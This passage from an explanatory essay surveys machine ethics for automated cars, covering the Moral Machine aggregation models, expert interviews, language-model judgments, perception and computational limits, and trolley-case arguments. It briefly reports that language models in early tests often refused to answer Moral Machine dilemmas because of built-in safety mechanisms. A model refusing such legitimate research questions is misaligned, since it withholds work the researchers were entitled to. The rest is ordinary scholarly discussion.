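| Average | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three voters would save the adults, but averaging the voters' weights leads to saving the child. Voter 3 has more influence because of a large weight, and in this model a voter can get large weights simply by answering very consistently.

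Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging changed the result. In 3,000 cases with two options each, the average model chose the same winner as a vote based on the individual models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, the figure was 95.1%. Averaging therefore changed few results, but these percentages don't measure moral accuracy.

The individual models are a weaker point. In a simulation with ten features instead of 23, models based on 30 answers per voter led to the right winner in 84.3% of cases, and models based on 100 answers in 92.4%. Real visitors gave about 14 answers each. The researchers expected much of the resulting error to cancel out across so many people. Averaging does cancel random errors, but it would not cancel an error that most visitors shared, such as misreading the pictures in the same way.

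The finished system represents ethics explicitly, although no engineer wrote the values. It stores weights for features such as a child or an illegal crossing and uses them to choose. Anyone can read the 23 weights and object to one of them. Noothigattu and colleagues accepted that people may object to a car that considers gender and profession at all. Leaving a feature out is also a choice, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out about race and ethnicity, which the Moral Machine did not include. The data also lack probabilities and degrees of injury, so the weights could not simply replace those in a planner that compares small risks.

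The same approach is easier to defend when the voters know the subject. Some of the researchers also used it to decide which organisations in Pittsburgh should receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff took part, and many of them answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted individual choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### Does agreement make a choice right?

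The philosopher John Harris attacked the whole approach in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). In his account, researchers find out which deaths the public would prefer, present this as public agreement, and treat the agreement as moral permission to program cars accordingly. Harris denied that agreement gives this permission. If it is wrong to kill someone for being old, it is still wrong when most people approve.

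*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that a researcher who grades a car's decisions by how closely they match survey results is using those results as a proxy for moral facts.

Awad and colleagues wrote in their 2018 paper that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. They discussed one preference that experts had already rejected. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues argued that officials who decide not to give children priority need to know how strongly the public objects, so that they can explain the rule and prepare for the anger when a car kills a child.

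This is a good defence of surveys, because an official can learn from a poll and still overrule it, and public opinion is a reasonable way to break a tie when experts are evenly divided. It is weaker as a defence of the voting system, where the average preference determines the victim and no official reviews the choice. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to add legal and ethical principles later and keep the vote as a fallback, which would reduce the problem. For instance, a rule against considering age could remove the weights on age before the car used them.

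The defence also depends on the survey measuring what people want. If Bigman and Gray are right, an official who relied on the Moral Machine might prepare for public anger about equal treatment that most people would have asked for.

### What experts said under pressure

Engineers and regulators know more about automated cars than most people who give their moral judgments on a website. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts. Of these, 33 had worked directly on developing automated vehicles, 10 had related experience in automation or traffic management, and three worked for regulators.

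The interviewers presented two cases. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend, finds two pedestrians on the road and has to hit one of them. The interviewers gave no details about the pedestrians and asked what the expert would want to know before programming the car. In the second, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

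After each expert answered, the interviewer changed the case to challenge that answer. If the expert wanted to protect the pedestrian, for example, the interviewer might add passengers to the car or make the passengers children. Eight experts changed their minds about both cases, 13 about neither, six about only the first and two about only the second. Another 11 wavered without committing to a new answer, and six avoided the question.

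The number of lives was the most common consideration, and 17 experts used it to explain why they had changed or kept their answer. Some favoured steering away from groups for the practical reason that software can predict one person's movements more easily than several people's.

Ten experts gave priority to the rules of the road. Some of them changed their answer to the first case when they heard that one pedestrian might be on the wrong side of the road. In the second case, four refused to send the car onto the pavement no matter how many people were in the car. One of the ten warned that programmers who allow a car to break rules will soon run out of exceptions to list.

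Ten experts also considered who had created the danger. Eight of them would not give up the view that the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling by car and the pedestrian had not. One applied this even to children, because their parents had chosen the vehicle. The responsibility term in the Munich planner is a milder version of the same idea.

Five experts thought a person's character or value to society should count, and three would always protect the occupant. The first view could hardly guide a design, because no car's sensors could tell a good person from a bad one.

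The method is suited to finding out why people hold a view. It can't show how common a view is among engineers, because the researchers selected people for their expertise and asked them to suggest others, and nearly all the participants worked in Western countries. Each expert also faced different challenges, and one who kept an answer may have met a weaker challenge, so the study can't establish whether the experts give more weight to numbers than to rules.

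The six experts who avoided the question gave the researchers little detail, but some of their answers are interesting from an engineering perspective. One denied that the car had only two options and wanted it to distribute risk according to several principles, which is roughly how a trajectory planner works.

### Asking a language model

Language models, the software behind chatbots, learn from text written by a great many people. Researchers can therefore give a model driving dilemmas and compare its answers with those of visitors to the Moral Machine.

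Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, did this with 75 versions of models, most of which answered 10,000 dilemmas. For each version, Takemoto calculated the same nine effects that Awad and colleagues had measured in people, then the overall distance, *D*, between the two sets of effects. Larger models were generally closer to people. If *S* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the trend was:

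*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger would be about 21% closer to people's judgments, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Size accounted for only about half of the variation, and Takemoto had to use estimates for companies that do not publish the size of their models.

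Matching human judgments more closely does not always make a model better. The human results include preferences for sparing fit people and those of higher status. A model that ignored fitness and status would therefore count as further from human judgments on both, even though it would be better by the German commission's rule.

The answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that older models, including GPT-4, changed their answers when researchers assigned them a persona, and that the persona's political orientation made the most difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which covers moral conflicts in general, found four models fairly stable under superficial changes to a story but highly sensitive to its point of view.

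The order of two options can affect a model's answer, so *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented every pair in both orders. The paper notes that order and wording also affect people's moral judgments, so a model whose answers shift is not necessarily less reliable than a person.

Some shifts in judgment may even be reasonable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models general dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a kidnapper to save hostages. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The changes had effects of similar size in a survey of 132 people, but people responded most strongly to family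 ties, while most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits. A model could therefore agree with people about the original dilemma and still respond differently when the details changed.

In Takemoto's study, the model received a written list of who would die under each option, whereas a car has to select from many possible paths in a fraction of a second, using uncertain sensor readings. To advise a planner, a language model would need another system to describe the scene correctly. Its answer would affect the car only if the planner used it, for example to set the weights for risk.

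Two details of these studies show how large the difference is. Sauter and Schirmer asked each question 60 times and calculated how often a model chose each action, whereas a car can act only once in an emergency. If a model chose to swerve in 30% of its answers, three in ten identical cars might swerve in the same emergency. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models in early tests frequently refused to answer Moral Machine dilemmas because of their built-in safety mechanisms. Driving software has no such option, because a moving car will follow some path even if the software makes no choice.

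### One network from camera to steering

A car can also learn from what drivers do instead of what people say is right. In end-to-end driving, engineers train one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands, or into a path for the car to follow. They use recordings of human driving to adjust the network's millions of parameters until its output is close to what the drivers did. In 2016, engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia trained such a network to steer, and it learned to detect the edges of the road although nobody had labelled them in the images.

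A network trained on considerate drivers may slow down near children and leave cyclists plenty of room. But engineers cannot find a setting in it for the cyclist's risk, because the extra room results from many parameters that also affect how the car handles junctions and parked vans.

This makes mistakes hard to correct. If a car using the Munich planner passed too close to bicycles with child trailers, engineers could correct the estimate of harm or raise its weight. To fix the same mistake in an end-to-end network, they would usually collect more examples of drivers passing trailers safely, retrain the network, and check that nothing else had become worse. They could also add a separate safety layer that rejects paths too close to a bicycle, but the ethical rule would then be in that layer, not in the network.

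The moral choices are mostly in the training data. If the company records ordinary drivers, the network may learn their bad habits, such as squeezing past cyclists on narrow roads. If it keeps only recordings of careful drivers, somebody has to decide what counts as careful driving. Neither method measures what people think drivers should do, which the Moral Machine was at least an attempt to find out.

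Researchers may sometimes be able to find an ethical consideration inside a trained network. Sauter and Schirmer located a pattern in the internal activity of language models that was linked to how strongly context changed their moral judgments. Strengthening or weakening this pattern could make a model more or less sensitive to context. If engineers could do the same for a driving network's response to cyclists, they could correct that response more directly, but they would still have to show that the change affected only what they intended.

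Some newer driving networks also produce written explanations of their actions, such as "slowing down because a child is near the kerb". These count as explicit ethical reasoning only if the system uses them to choose its path. If the network produces the path first and the explanation afterwards, or produces both from the same images without either affecting the other, the explanation is only commentary, even if it is accurate.

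Checking whether a model's explanation matches its answer is a start. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 language models on 27 trolley cases and measured how often the two conflicted. A conflict is a bad sign, but agreement does not prove that the explanation influenced the answer.

To test whether the sentence affects the car's path, engineers could keep the camera images the same, replace "a child is near the kerb" with "the pavement is empty", and let the network continue from there. If the car no longer slows down, the sentence helped to determine the path, and the system represented the child's presence explicitly in a form that people can read and correct. If the car slows down as before, people could not correct its driving by editing the sentence.

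## Limits of perception, computation and moral rules

A car that slows down because a child is near the kerb has to detect the child, predict where its possible actions would lead, and apply some standard for choosing among those actions, all before the child moves. Critics of machine ethics have found obstacles at every step. Some of these limit what explicit ethics can do, and others would rule it out if the arguments behind them were sound.

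### What sensors can supply

Automated cars are good at measuring the position and speed of objects. Waymo says the sensors on its sixth-generation taxi, which it presented in 2024, cover up to 500 metres. That is ten times the distance at which the Dutch test train's camera consistently detected a person.

Even so, a car never has complete information. Roff lists the reasons: sensors have limited range and fidelity, objects hide other objects, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing the last readings. At 50 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second means the car is 1.4 metres further on. The facts that matter morally also differ in how easily a car can get them:

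| Fact | What the car can establish | What engineers can do about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | Accurate while the road user is in view | Slow the car where a parked van could hide someone |
| Type of road user | Usually right for common types, less so for unusual combinations | Treat an unidentified object as a possible person |
| Age | A guess from height and build | Assume that any pedestrian could be a child |
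| Intention | A probability, based on movement and posture | Prepare for several possible movements |
| Number of people in a vehicle | Seldom visible | Use an average for that type of vehicle |

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows that a car can detect someone in time to stop but fail to identify her or predict her path. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed her as she pushed her bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At its speed, it was then over 100 metres away and had room to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her and never settled on a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* adds that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers. Better ethical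 rules would not have saved her, because the software could apply a rule about pedestrians only to someone it had classified as one.

A rule based on age is hard to apply even when the car has detected a person. Suppose software labels 90% of children and 90% of adults correctly, and one pedestrian in ten is a child. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, it would label 90 of the 100 children as children, but also 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the pedestrians it labels as children would be adults, so a car that gave children priority would often give it to an adult by mistake.

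Children can also be harder to detect. In 2023, researchers at King's College London and partner universities tested eight pedestrian detectors from published research and found that detection accuracy was about 20% higher for adults than for children. The detectors used only camera images, so the result is weak evidence about driverless taxis that also have lidar. Still, a planner that gives everyone equal weight will not treat children equally if the vehicle more often fails to detect them.

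Perception therefore limits explicit ethics but doesn't rule it out. A planner can estimate harm from position, speed and type of road user, as the Munich planner does, but it cannot apply a principle that depends on facts it lacks. Not knowing people's ages matters little, because Germany's ethics commission ruled out using age anyway. Not knowing how many people are in a vehicle matters more, since so many people think numbers matter. Vehicles could transmit how many people they carry, but owners would then have a reason to make their cars report passengers who aren't there.

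### Consequences without a natural end

Even with all the facts it needs, a utilitarian machine would still have to predict the consequences of each action. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser argued that this task has no natural end. If a car brakes for a cyclist, for example, the driver behind may miss a job interview, take a different job and move to another city. Allen and colleagues repeated the point in 2006, writing that the "essentially limitless consequences of any action" seem to put some key ethical principles beyond effective computation.

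Engineers limit how far ahead the computer must predict harm. The Munich planner looks only two seconds ahead. Another method discounts future harm by multiplying a harm *t* steps ahead by *γᵗ*, where *γ* is a number below 1. If the harm in any one step is limited, harm after step *n* makes up at most *γⁿ* of the largest possible discounted total. With *γ* at 0.9, harm after 50 steps makes up at most about 0.5% of that total, so the computer can ignore it.

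That solves the mathematical problem by making the moral assumption that later harm matters less. Suppose a car stops in front of an ambulance, and the patient dies 20 minutes later. A planner that looks two seconds ahead counts no harm. Engineers can add a penalty for blocking ambulances, but only if they think of the case themselves.

Because an action's consequences are endless, neither a machine nor a person can be certain of having found the best action. Utilitarians have long had an answer to this. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered the utilitarian principle as a standard for judging actions, rather than as a procedure to follow before each one.

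### What "intractable" means

Some problems remain too hard to solve even when the consequences are known and finite. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call it intractable if the time grows faster, for example by doubling with each added item.

Choosing one action from a list is tractable. In Stenseke's simplest case, the machine can look up the moral value of each action and only has to find the highest, so doubling the number of actions about doubles the search time. A trajectory planner's choice from a fixed set of paths is similar.

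The difficulty begins when actions combine. Imagine a control room dealing with a fire in a rail tunnel. Staff can start fans, open doors, move other trains and so on, and these measures affect each other. A fan may help if passengers have already left by the west exit, and blow smoke at them if they have not. The value of a plan is then not the sum of its parts, and to be sure of finding the best one, a computer may have to examine every combination:

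| Available measures | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checks a billion plans a second would take a hundredth of a second to check all the ordered plans for ten measures, but about 210 years for 20 measures. A faster computer hardly helps, because one 21 times as fast could handle only one more measure in the same 210 years.

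The problem is harder when a car cannot observe everything, because it has to keep probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a pedestrian will step out, and update them as it drives. Stenseke surveys results showing that finding the best strategy under these conditions is generally intractable for a fixed number of steps. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

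### Good enough, and in time

These results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case. Engineers can limit this computation by keeping the problem small, as with ten measures instead of 20. They can also use a program that returns the best plan it has found when time runs out, or one that examines only a sample of the plans.

A planner that samples possible paths can miss every good one. If one path in a hundred would spare the cyclist and the planner tries 100 paths at random, it will miss all the good ones about 37% of the time. With 300 paths, this falls to about 5%. Roff observes that any approximation gives up the guarantee that the system will act optimally.

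Some approximation methods guarantee a result within a certain distance of the best, but somebody has to decide what distance is acceptable. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches 50. If the numbers stood for lives saved, few people would call the approximation close enough.

Fixed rules often take less computation to apply. Stenseke cites a study of action plans in which the time needed to check a plan against certain duties grew in proportion to the plan's size, while judging plans by utilitarian standards was intractable. This is a practical reason to use the ranked rules and hard constraints that many engineers prefer. But the advantage shrinks as the rules become more expressive. Some logics that can represent obligations, several agents and time are intractable, and at least one is undecidable.

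Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim for the best they can build with limited resources. This is reasonable, but it is a weak objection to explicit ethics, because nobody has proposed a perfect machine and human drivers face the same limits. Stenseke also cautions that a complexity analysis reveals little about a car's moral competence unless it accounts for that car's own capacities.

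### The halting problem

A more ambitious argument tries to show that computation rules out moral agency altogether. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) directs it at machines that learn their moral principles from examples. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Such a machine answers a moral question by running a program.
2. Any program it runs is equivalent to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.
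3. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem.
4. It is therefore impossible to build a "Moral Checking Machine" that establishes in advance whether the machine will reach an answer, and it may never reach one.
5. A moral agent must be able to decide, and simply carrying on with an earlier action is not deciding.
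6. So the machine is not a moral agent.

The paper illustrates this with a military drone that may fail to decide between its possible actions.

Turing's result in the third step is beyond dispute, and its proof is short. Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program would stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

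The fourth step goes further than Turing's proof supports. Turing proved that no single checker can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, and often do. A planner that scores 500 paths and picks the best will stop, provided that each score takes a limited time.

If designers cannot prove that the calculation will finish in time, they can add a time-out. A separate timer interrupts the calculation after, say, 50 milliseconds, and the car takes a default action such as braking in its lane. The system then always produces an action in time, even if the calculation would have run forever.

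The fifth step seems to answer this, since a car that times out has not finished deliberating. But the car need not default to whatever it was doing before. Engineers can choose different defaults for a motorway, a junction and a level crossing, and do so for ethical reasons. A human driver who brakes because there is no time to think has also cut deliberation short, and few people would deny that driver moral agency. The premise might still matter to whether the car is an agent in the strong sense, but it does not stop engineers from building explicit ethics into the car. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* itself leaves open the case of machines that follow programmed rules.

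A time-out guarantees an action, but the action may be a bad one. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact and began the programmed response of pulling over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over was the wrong default for a car with a person underneath it, even though the software had finished its calculations.

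### A moral question no program can always answer

The halting problem bears on machines meant to answer any moral question. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents a hypothetical case at a railway junction. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for an automatic set of points. She hands over the complete source code, but she may have hidden an instruction in it that will one day send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it is not.

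The code contains all the information needed to find the right answer, but no program can find it for every piece of software she might have written. This is true even if she promises that her software always responds quickly, because the robot has to consider every possible input.

In practice, the robot could refuse any software that it cannot prove safe. It would then detain every guilty engineer, but sometimes an innocent one too. Railways avoid the problem by requiring signalling software in a form that people can verify, instead of trying to judge arbitrary code. Real computers also have finite memory, so the problem is decidable in principle, because a program could check all their states. It is still intractable, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

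A general moral reasoner therefore cannot accept every question, always finish computing and always be right, so its designers have to give up at least one of these. A car's designers limit the questions it has to decide, and usually accept some wrong answers as well. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard would do better than the robot. If human reasoning is also a kind of computation, the same limit applies to people.

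### Can anyone write morality down?

Computer scientists start from a well-defined problem, such as finding the plan with the highest moral value. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can define morality in that way.

John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully people write the rules, they will find cases in which applying the rules mechanically seems wrong to them. McDowell thought a virtuous person instead sees which feature of a situation matters most.

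Jonathan Dancy's particularism explains why rules might keep failing. He argued that a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. A pedestrian who waves at a car from the roadside is usually letting it pass, which is a reason to drive on, but if she is waving because her friend has collapsed, the wave is a reason to stop. An engineer can add an exception for emergencies, but the pedestrian may also be distracting the driver from an accomplice, or greeting a neighbour. Dancy thought that such exceptions could be endless.

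Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. People could not do this unless right actions shared some pattern, though the pattern might be too complicated to write as a principle.

A trained neural network can pick up patterns that nobody can state. So if McDowell and Dancy are right only that people cannot write down adequate moral principles, their argument counts against purely top-down design, but engineers could still train a system on examples. If no finite procedure could match good moral judgment, then no computer could, including one running a trained network, which is also a finite procedure. Neither philosopher proved this stronger claim, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish it by producing examples one at a time.

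Moral terms such as "generous" and "selfish" cause a related problem. Philosophers call them thick concepts because they describe behaviour and evaluate it at the same time. Stenseke notes that it is still an open question how far a computer could grasp such terms. British law relies on one when it requires drivers to show "reasonable consideration" for others. An engineer can replace this requirement with a minimum distance from cyclists, but a car can keep that distance and still be inconsiderate, for instance by following a cyclist for a mile with its headlights on full beam.

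### Driving as a restricted domain

Engineers can reply that a car does not need all of morality. It can steer, brake, accelerate, signal and do little else. It has a traffic code to follow, and its makers can restrict it to certain streets and weather. Within those limits, a finite set of rules might be good enough, even if no finite set covers all of ethics. Allen and colleagues called this "bounded morality".

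For most driving the reply is convincing. Keeping a safe distance, yielding at crossings and slowing near schools rarely call for subtle moral perception. The reply is weaker when something from outside traffic enters the situation:

- A passenger has a heart attack, and the hospital is two minutes away through a red light.
- People surround the car. They may be protesters, whom it should wait for, or attackers, from whom the passenger needs to escape.
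- A stranger bangs on the window of an empty taxi and asks to be let in because someone is chasing her.

An autonomous car has only a few possible movements, but the reasons for choosing one can come from any part of human life. Engineers could write a rule for each case they have seen, but the next one would be different.

In such cases, a car can stop and call a remote operator, much as a driverless metro refers emergencies to its control centre. A person then handles the part of the job that has not been codified, though this takes longer. The arrangement works when the car has time to stop and detects that something is unusual. If it detects only an obstacle near the door, nothing triggers a call. Uncodifiability therefore limits the range of explicit ethics on the road, and how much depends partly on whether a car can detect that its rules no longer fit.

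### Choosing when theories conflict

Ethical theories may give different answers even for cases that designers can describe exactly. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 literature review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports two views of this problem. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins hold that universal agreement on which theory to program is impossible. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply that disagreement makes building moral machines harder but not impossible, and that people disagree about human decisions too. According to the review, Formosa and Ryan would judge such machines by their consequences rather than by whether each decision is correct. This approach is practical, but it favours consequentialism, which is one of the theories in dispute.

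A designer can begin with what moral theories agree on. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would all have a car stop for a pedestrian if it safely can, and they would agree on most other driving decisions too. Where the theories disagree, designers can turn to methods philosophers have developed for acting under moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about what is right even when the facts are clear.

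Suppose a car can brake in its lane or mount the pavement. Braking would cause an expected 0.35 serious injuries, and mounting the pavement 0.30. The designers give 60% credence to a theory on which the car should minimise injuries, and 40% to a duty-based theory on which endangering people on the pavement is wrong but braking is not.

The simplest method is to follow the most credible theory, so the car mounts the pavement. It would do so even if the designers were only 51% sure of that theory, and the other theory would have no influence.

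Another method multiplies how bad each theory considers an action by the credence in that theory, then adds the results. Let *k* be how bad it is to break the duty, measured in serious injuries:

- Braking: 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21
- Mounting the pavement: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × *k* = 0.18 + 0.4*k*

The car should brake if *k* is more than 0.075, that is, if endangering bystanders is more than about a thirteenth as bad as causing a serious injury. This method gives weight to both theories, but neither provides a value for *k*. If the duty is absolute, *k* is infinite, and even a 1% credence in the duty-based theory would determine what the car should do.

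Designers can avoid *k* by giving each theory votes in proportion to its credence, but with only two options, the more credible theory always wins. In a 2020 book on moral uncertainty, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommended multiplying each theory's credence by the value it assigns to an option and adding the results when theories measure value on a common scale, and a form of voting when they only rank the options.

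These methods help designers state their doubts precisely and see which doubts affect the car's behaviour. They do not remove the disagreement, because someone still has to choose the credences, the method and perhaps *k*, and people who disagree about ethics may disagree about those too.

### Testing without an answer key

Engineers normally test a system by comparing its output with the right answer. They can measure an image classifier's accuracy at 85%, for example, because people know what the pictures show. For a moral dilemma there may be no agreed answer, and as Roff puts it, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Survey results like the Moral Machine's cannot supply the right answer, since they show only what the public prefers.

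Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads paired descriptions of a person's action and a machine's action, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance. They recognised that acting like a human might be too low a standard. A car could pass by speeding and tailgating as people do, or fail because it was noticeably more patient than they are.

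Testers can do better by checking how a system's outputs relate to each other, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. They might change a pedestrian's sex or skin colour in a simulated scene and check that the car's path stays the same. They might also raise one person's risk while leaving everything else unchanged, and check that the path's score never improves. The Munich formula with equal weights would fail this second test, because its equality term can improve a path's score when the passenger's risk rises. A tester could discover this without a view on how close the car should pass to the cyclist.

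Testing is possible despite disagreement, because such tests find faults that almost everyone would want to correct. But many different planners can pass them, including one that always gives the passenger's safety twice the weight of the cyclist's.

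## Whether engineers should program moral choices

Two planners can pass every consistency test and still treat a cyclist differently, so somebody has to decide which is better. Some philosophers use trolley cases to help with such decisions, and others think this is a mistake. People also disagree more broadly about whether engineers should give a vehicle moral choices to make at all.

### Four objections to trolley cases

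Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defended trolley cases against four objections, one of which is that cars will never face such cases. Johannes Himmelreich argued that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while one moving too fast to avoid a crash probably has too little control to choose whom to hit. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports Rebecca Davnall's related argument that if a crash is unavoidable and the brakes work, braking hard is always safer than swerving.

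Keeling replied that a case can be useful even if it never happens. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still helps physicists understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real gases. Trolley cases similarly help philosophers find out which features of an action make it right or wrong.

For example, suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill several people. If the car accelerates, it will hit and kill the motorcyclist but save the crowd. A car that only had to minimise harm would have to accelerate. Keeling thought it would be permissible to brake, which suggests that doing harm is morally different from allowing it. Keeling was criticising researchers who had called avoiding harm a driver's "main safety goal", and took them to mean that nothing else matters,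 which goes further than what they wrote.

Nyholm and Jilles Smids had objected in 2016 that real crashes differ morally from trolley cases. Trolley cases leave out both responsibility and the uncertainty that Roff stressed. When students ask whether they would go to prison for pushing a man off a bridge, as they often do, their teachers usually tell them to set the question aside, but nobody can set aside legal responsibility after a real crash.

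Keeling answered that leaving out one consideration does not make the others irrelevant. If killing is worse than letting die, it is still worse when fault matters too. To deal with uncertainty, Keeling used the standard theory of decisions under risk, in which a car selects the action with the highest expected value:

Σ *cr*(*ω*ᵢ) × *u*(*x*ᵢ)

Here each *ω*ᵢ is a way the world might be, such as one in which a pedestrian steps into the road. The probability the car assigns to it is *cr*(*ω*ᵢ), and *u*(*x*ᵢ) is the moral value of the action's outcome in that case. Trolley cases help people decide what should count in *u*, and the car needs *u* whether or not it can predict the outcome with certainty.

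This answer is less convincing for duties. If *u* stays the same, the formula treats a 1% chance of killing someone as a hundredth as bad as killing them for certain. But if people have a right not to be endangered without their consent, the wrong may not shrink in proportion to the risk. Philosophers can't find out how much it shrinks by studying cases in which every outcome is certain.

Himmelreich also argued that trolley cases suit top-down design, while engineers increasingly use neural networks that learn from data. Keeling agreed that this rules out algorithms that take a trolley case as input. One of these, by Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival and selects the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance, but a real car would seldom know those chances. Keeling wanted philosophers to explain what makes an action right and engineers to use that explanation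 during design, without the car reasoning through it. Keeling may have conceded too much, since the Munich planner scores paths with an explicit cost function and engineers can add a layer of rules to a neural network.

Himmelreich's remaining objection was that trolley cases address the wrong question. He argued that because people disagree about moral principles, society needs a political compromise that most of them can accept. Keeling agreed that public acceptance is necessary but denied that it is enough, because a society could agree on an immoral rule. This is a good reply to anyone who would simply add up people's preferences. But Nyholm reads Himmelreich as proposing something closer to democratic deliberation, where people can use moral arguments to persuade each other. On that reading, Himmelreich's position is close to Keeling's.

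### Comparing cases instead of copying them

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argued that trolley cases resemble laboratory experiments. A philosopher compares two similar cases that people judge differently and tries to explain the judgments by how the cases differ. Many critics instead assume that philosophers find the right answer for a trolley and then apply it to a car, which would make every difference between the two a flaw.

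In one of Lawlor's examples, seven people are waiting to cross a British road. One runs across the approaching car's lane and reaches the empty lane beyond it. Five others follow too late and are in the car's path, while the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person who waited.

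Lawlor compared this with a trolley that can take any of three tracks, with five people on the track ahead and one on each of the others. Someone willing to divert the trolley would have no obvious reason to rule out the left track, but sending the car onto the pavement seems clearly wrong. Lawlor argued that this is because the pavement is a safe space, which cars should not enter even to reduce deaths. The first runner is also somewhere she is allowed to be, so the car should not hit her either. It should brake in its lane, and swerve only if swerving puts nobody else at more than a negligible risk.

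This rule has practical advantages. The car does not have to work out who is to blame, which it could hardly do if a gust of wind had blown two pedestrians into the road. People can also protect themselves by staying on the pavement, whatever others do.

The rule can also greatly increase the expected number of deaths. In another of Lawlor's cases, a truck appears in the path of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 1% chance that it will kill a pedestrian on the pavement. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8 if it stays and 0.01 if it swerves. Lawlor would still have it stay, even though the expected number of deaths is 180 times as high.

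Lawlor defended this by comparing the car to a surgeon who could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent. The procedure would be wrong even if it had only a 1% chance of killing him. But the surgeon needs the man's body to save the others, whereas the car's passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. Frances Kamm, a leading writer on trolley cases, has defended a principle that forbids killing someone merely as a means of saving others but sometimes permits killing as a side effect. If she is right, the surgeon's case does not settle what the car should do. Lawlor acknowledged that the cases differ but left it to opponents to show that the differences matter enough.

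Trolley cases are still unsuitable for grading cars. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems, misses the purpose of thought experiments. It also objects to treating survey answers as moral facts.

Pairs of cases like Lawlor's would be more useful in metamorphic testing. Testers might move one simulated pedestrian from the road to the pavement, see how the car's path changes, and ask the designers to justify the change.

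### Seven arguments for artificial moral agents

Trolley cases may help people think about autonomous cars without giving engineers a reason to build cars that reason morally. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that developers had offered no good reason to build artificial moral agents, meaning robots that reason morally without live human input and go beyond safety. They examined seven arguments for building such machines and rejected them all. Formosa and Ryan defended versions of most of these arguments in *Making Moral Machines*. Both papers are mainly about agents in the weak sense. For Formosa and Ryan, even a car that steers towards the lane with fewer pedestrians could count as a moral agent in this sense if it does so by applying a utilitarian rule.

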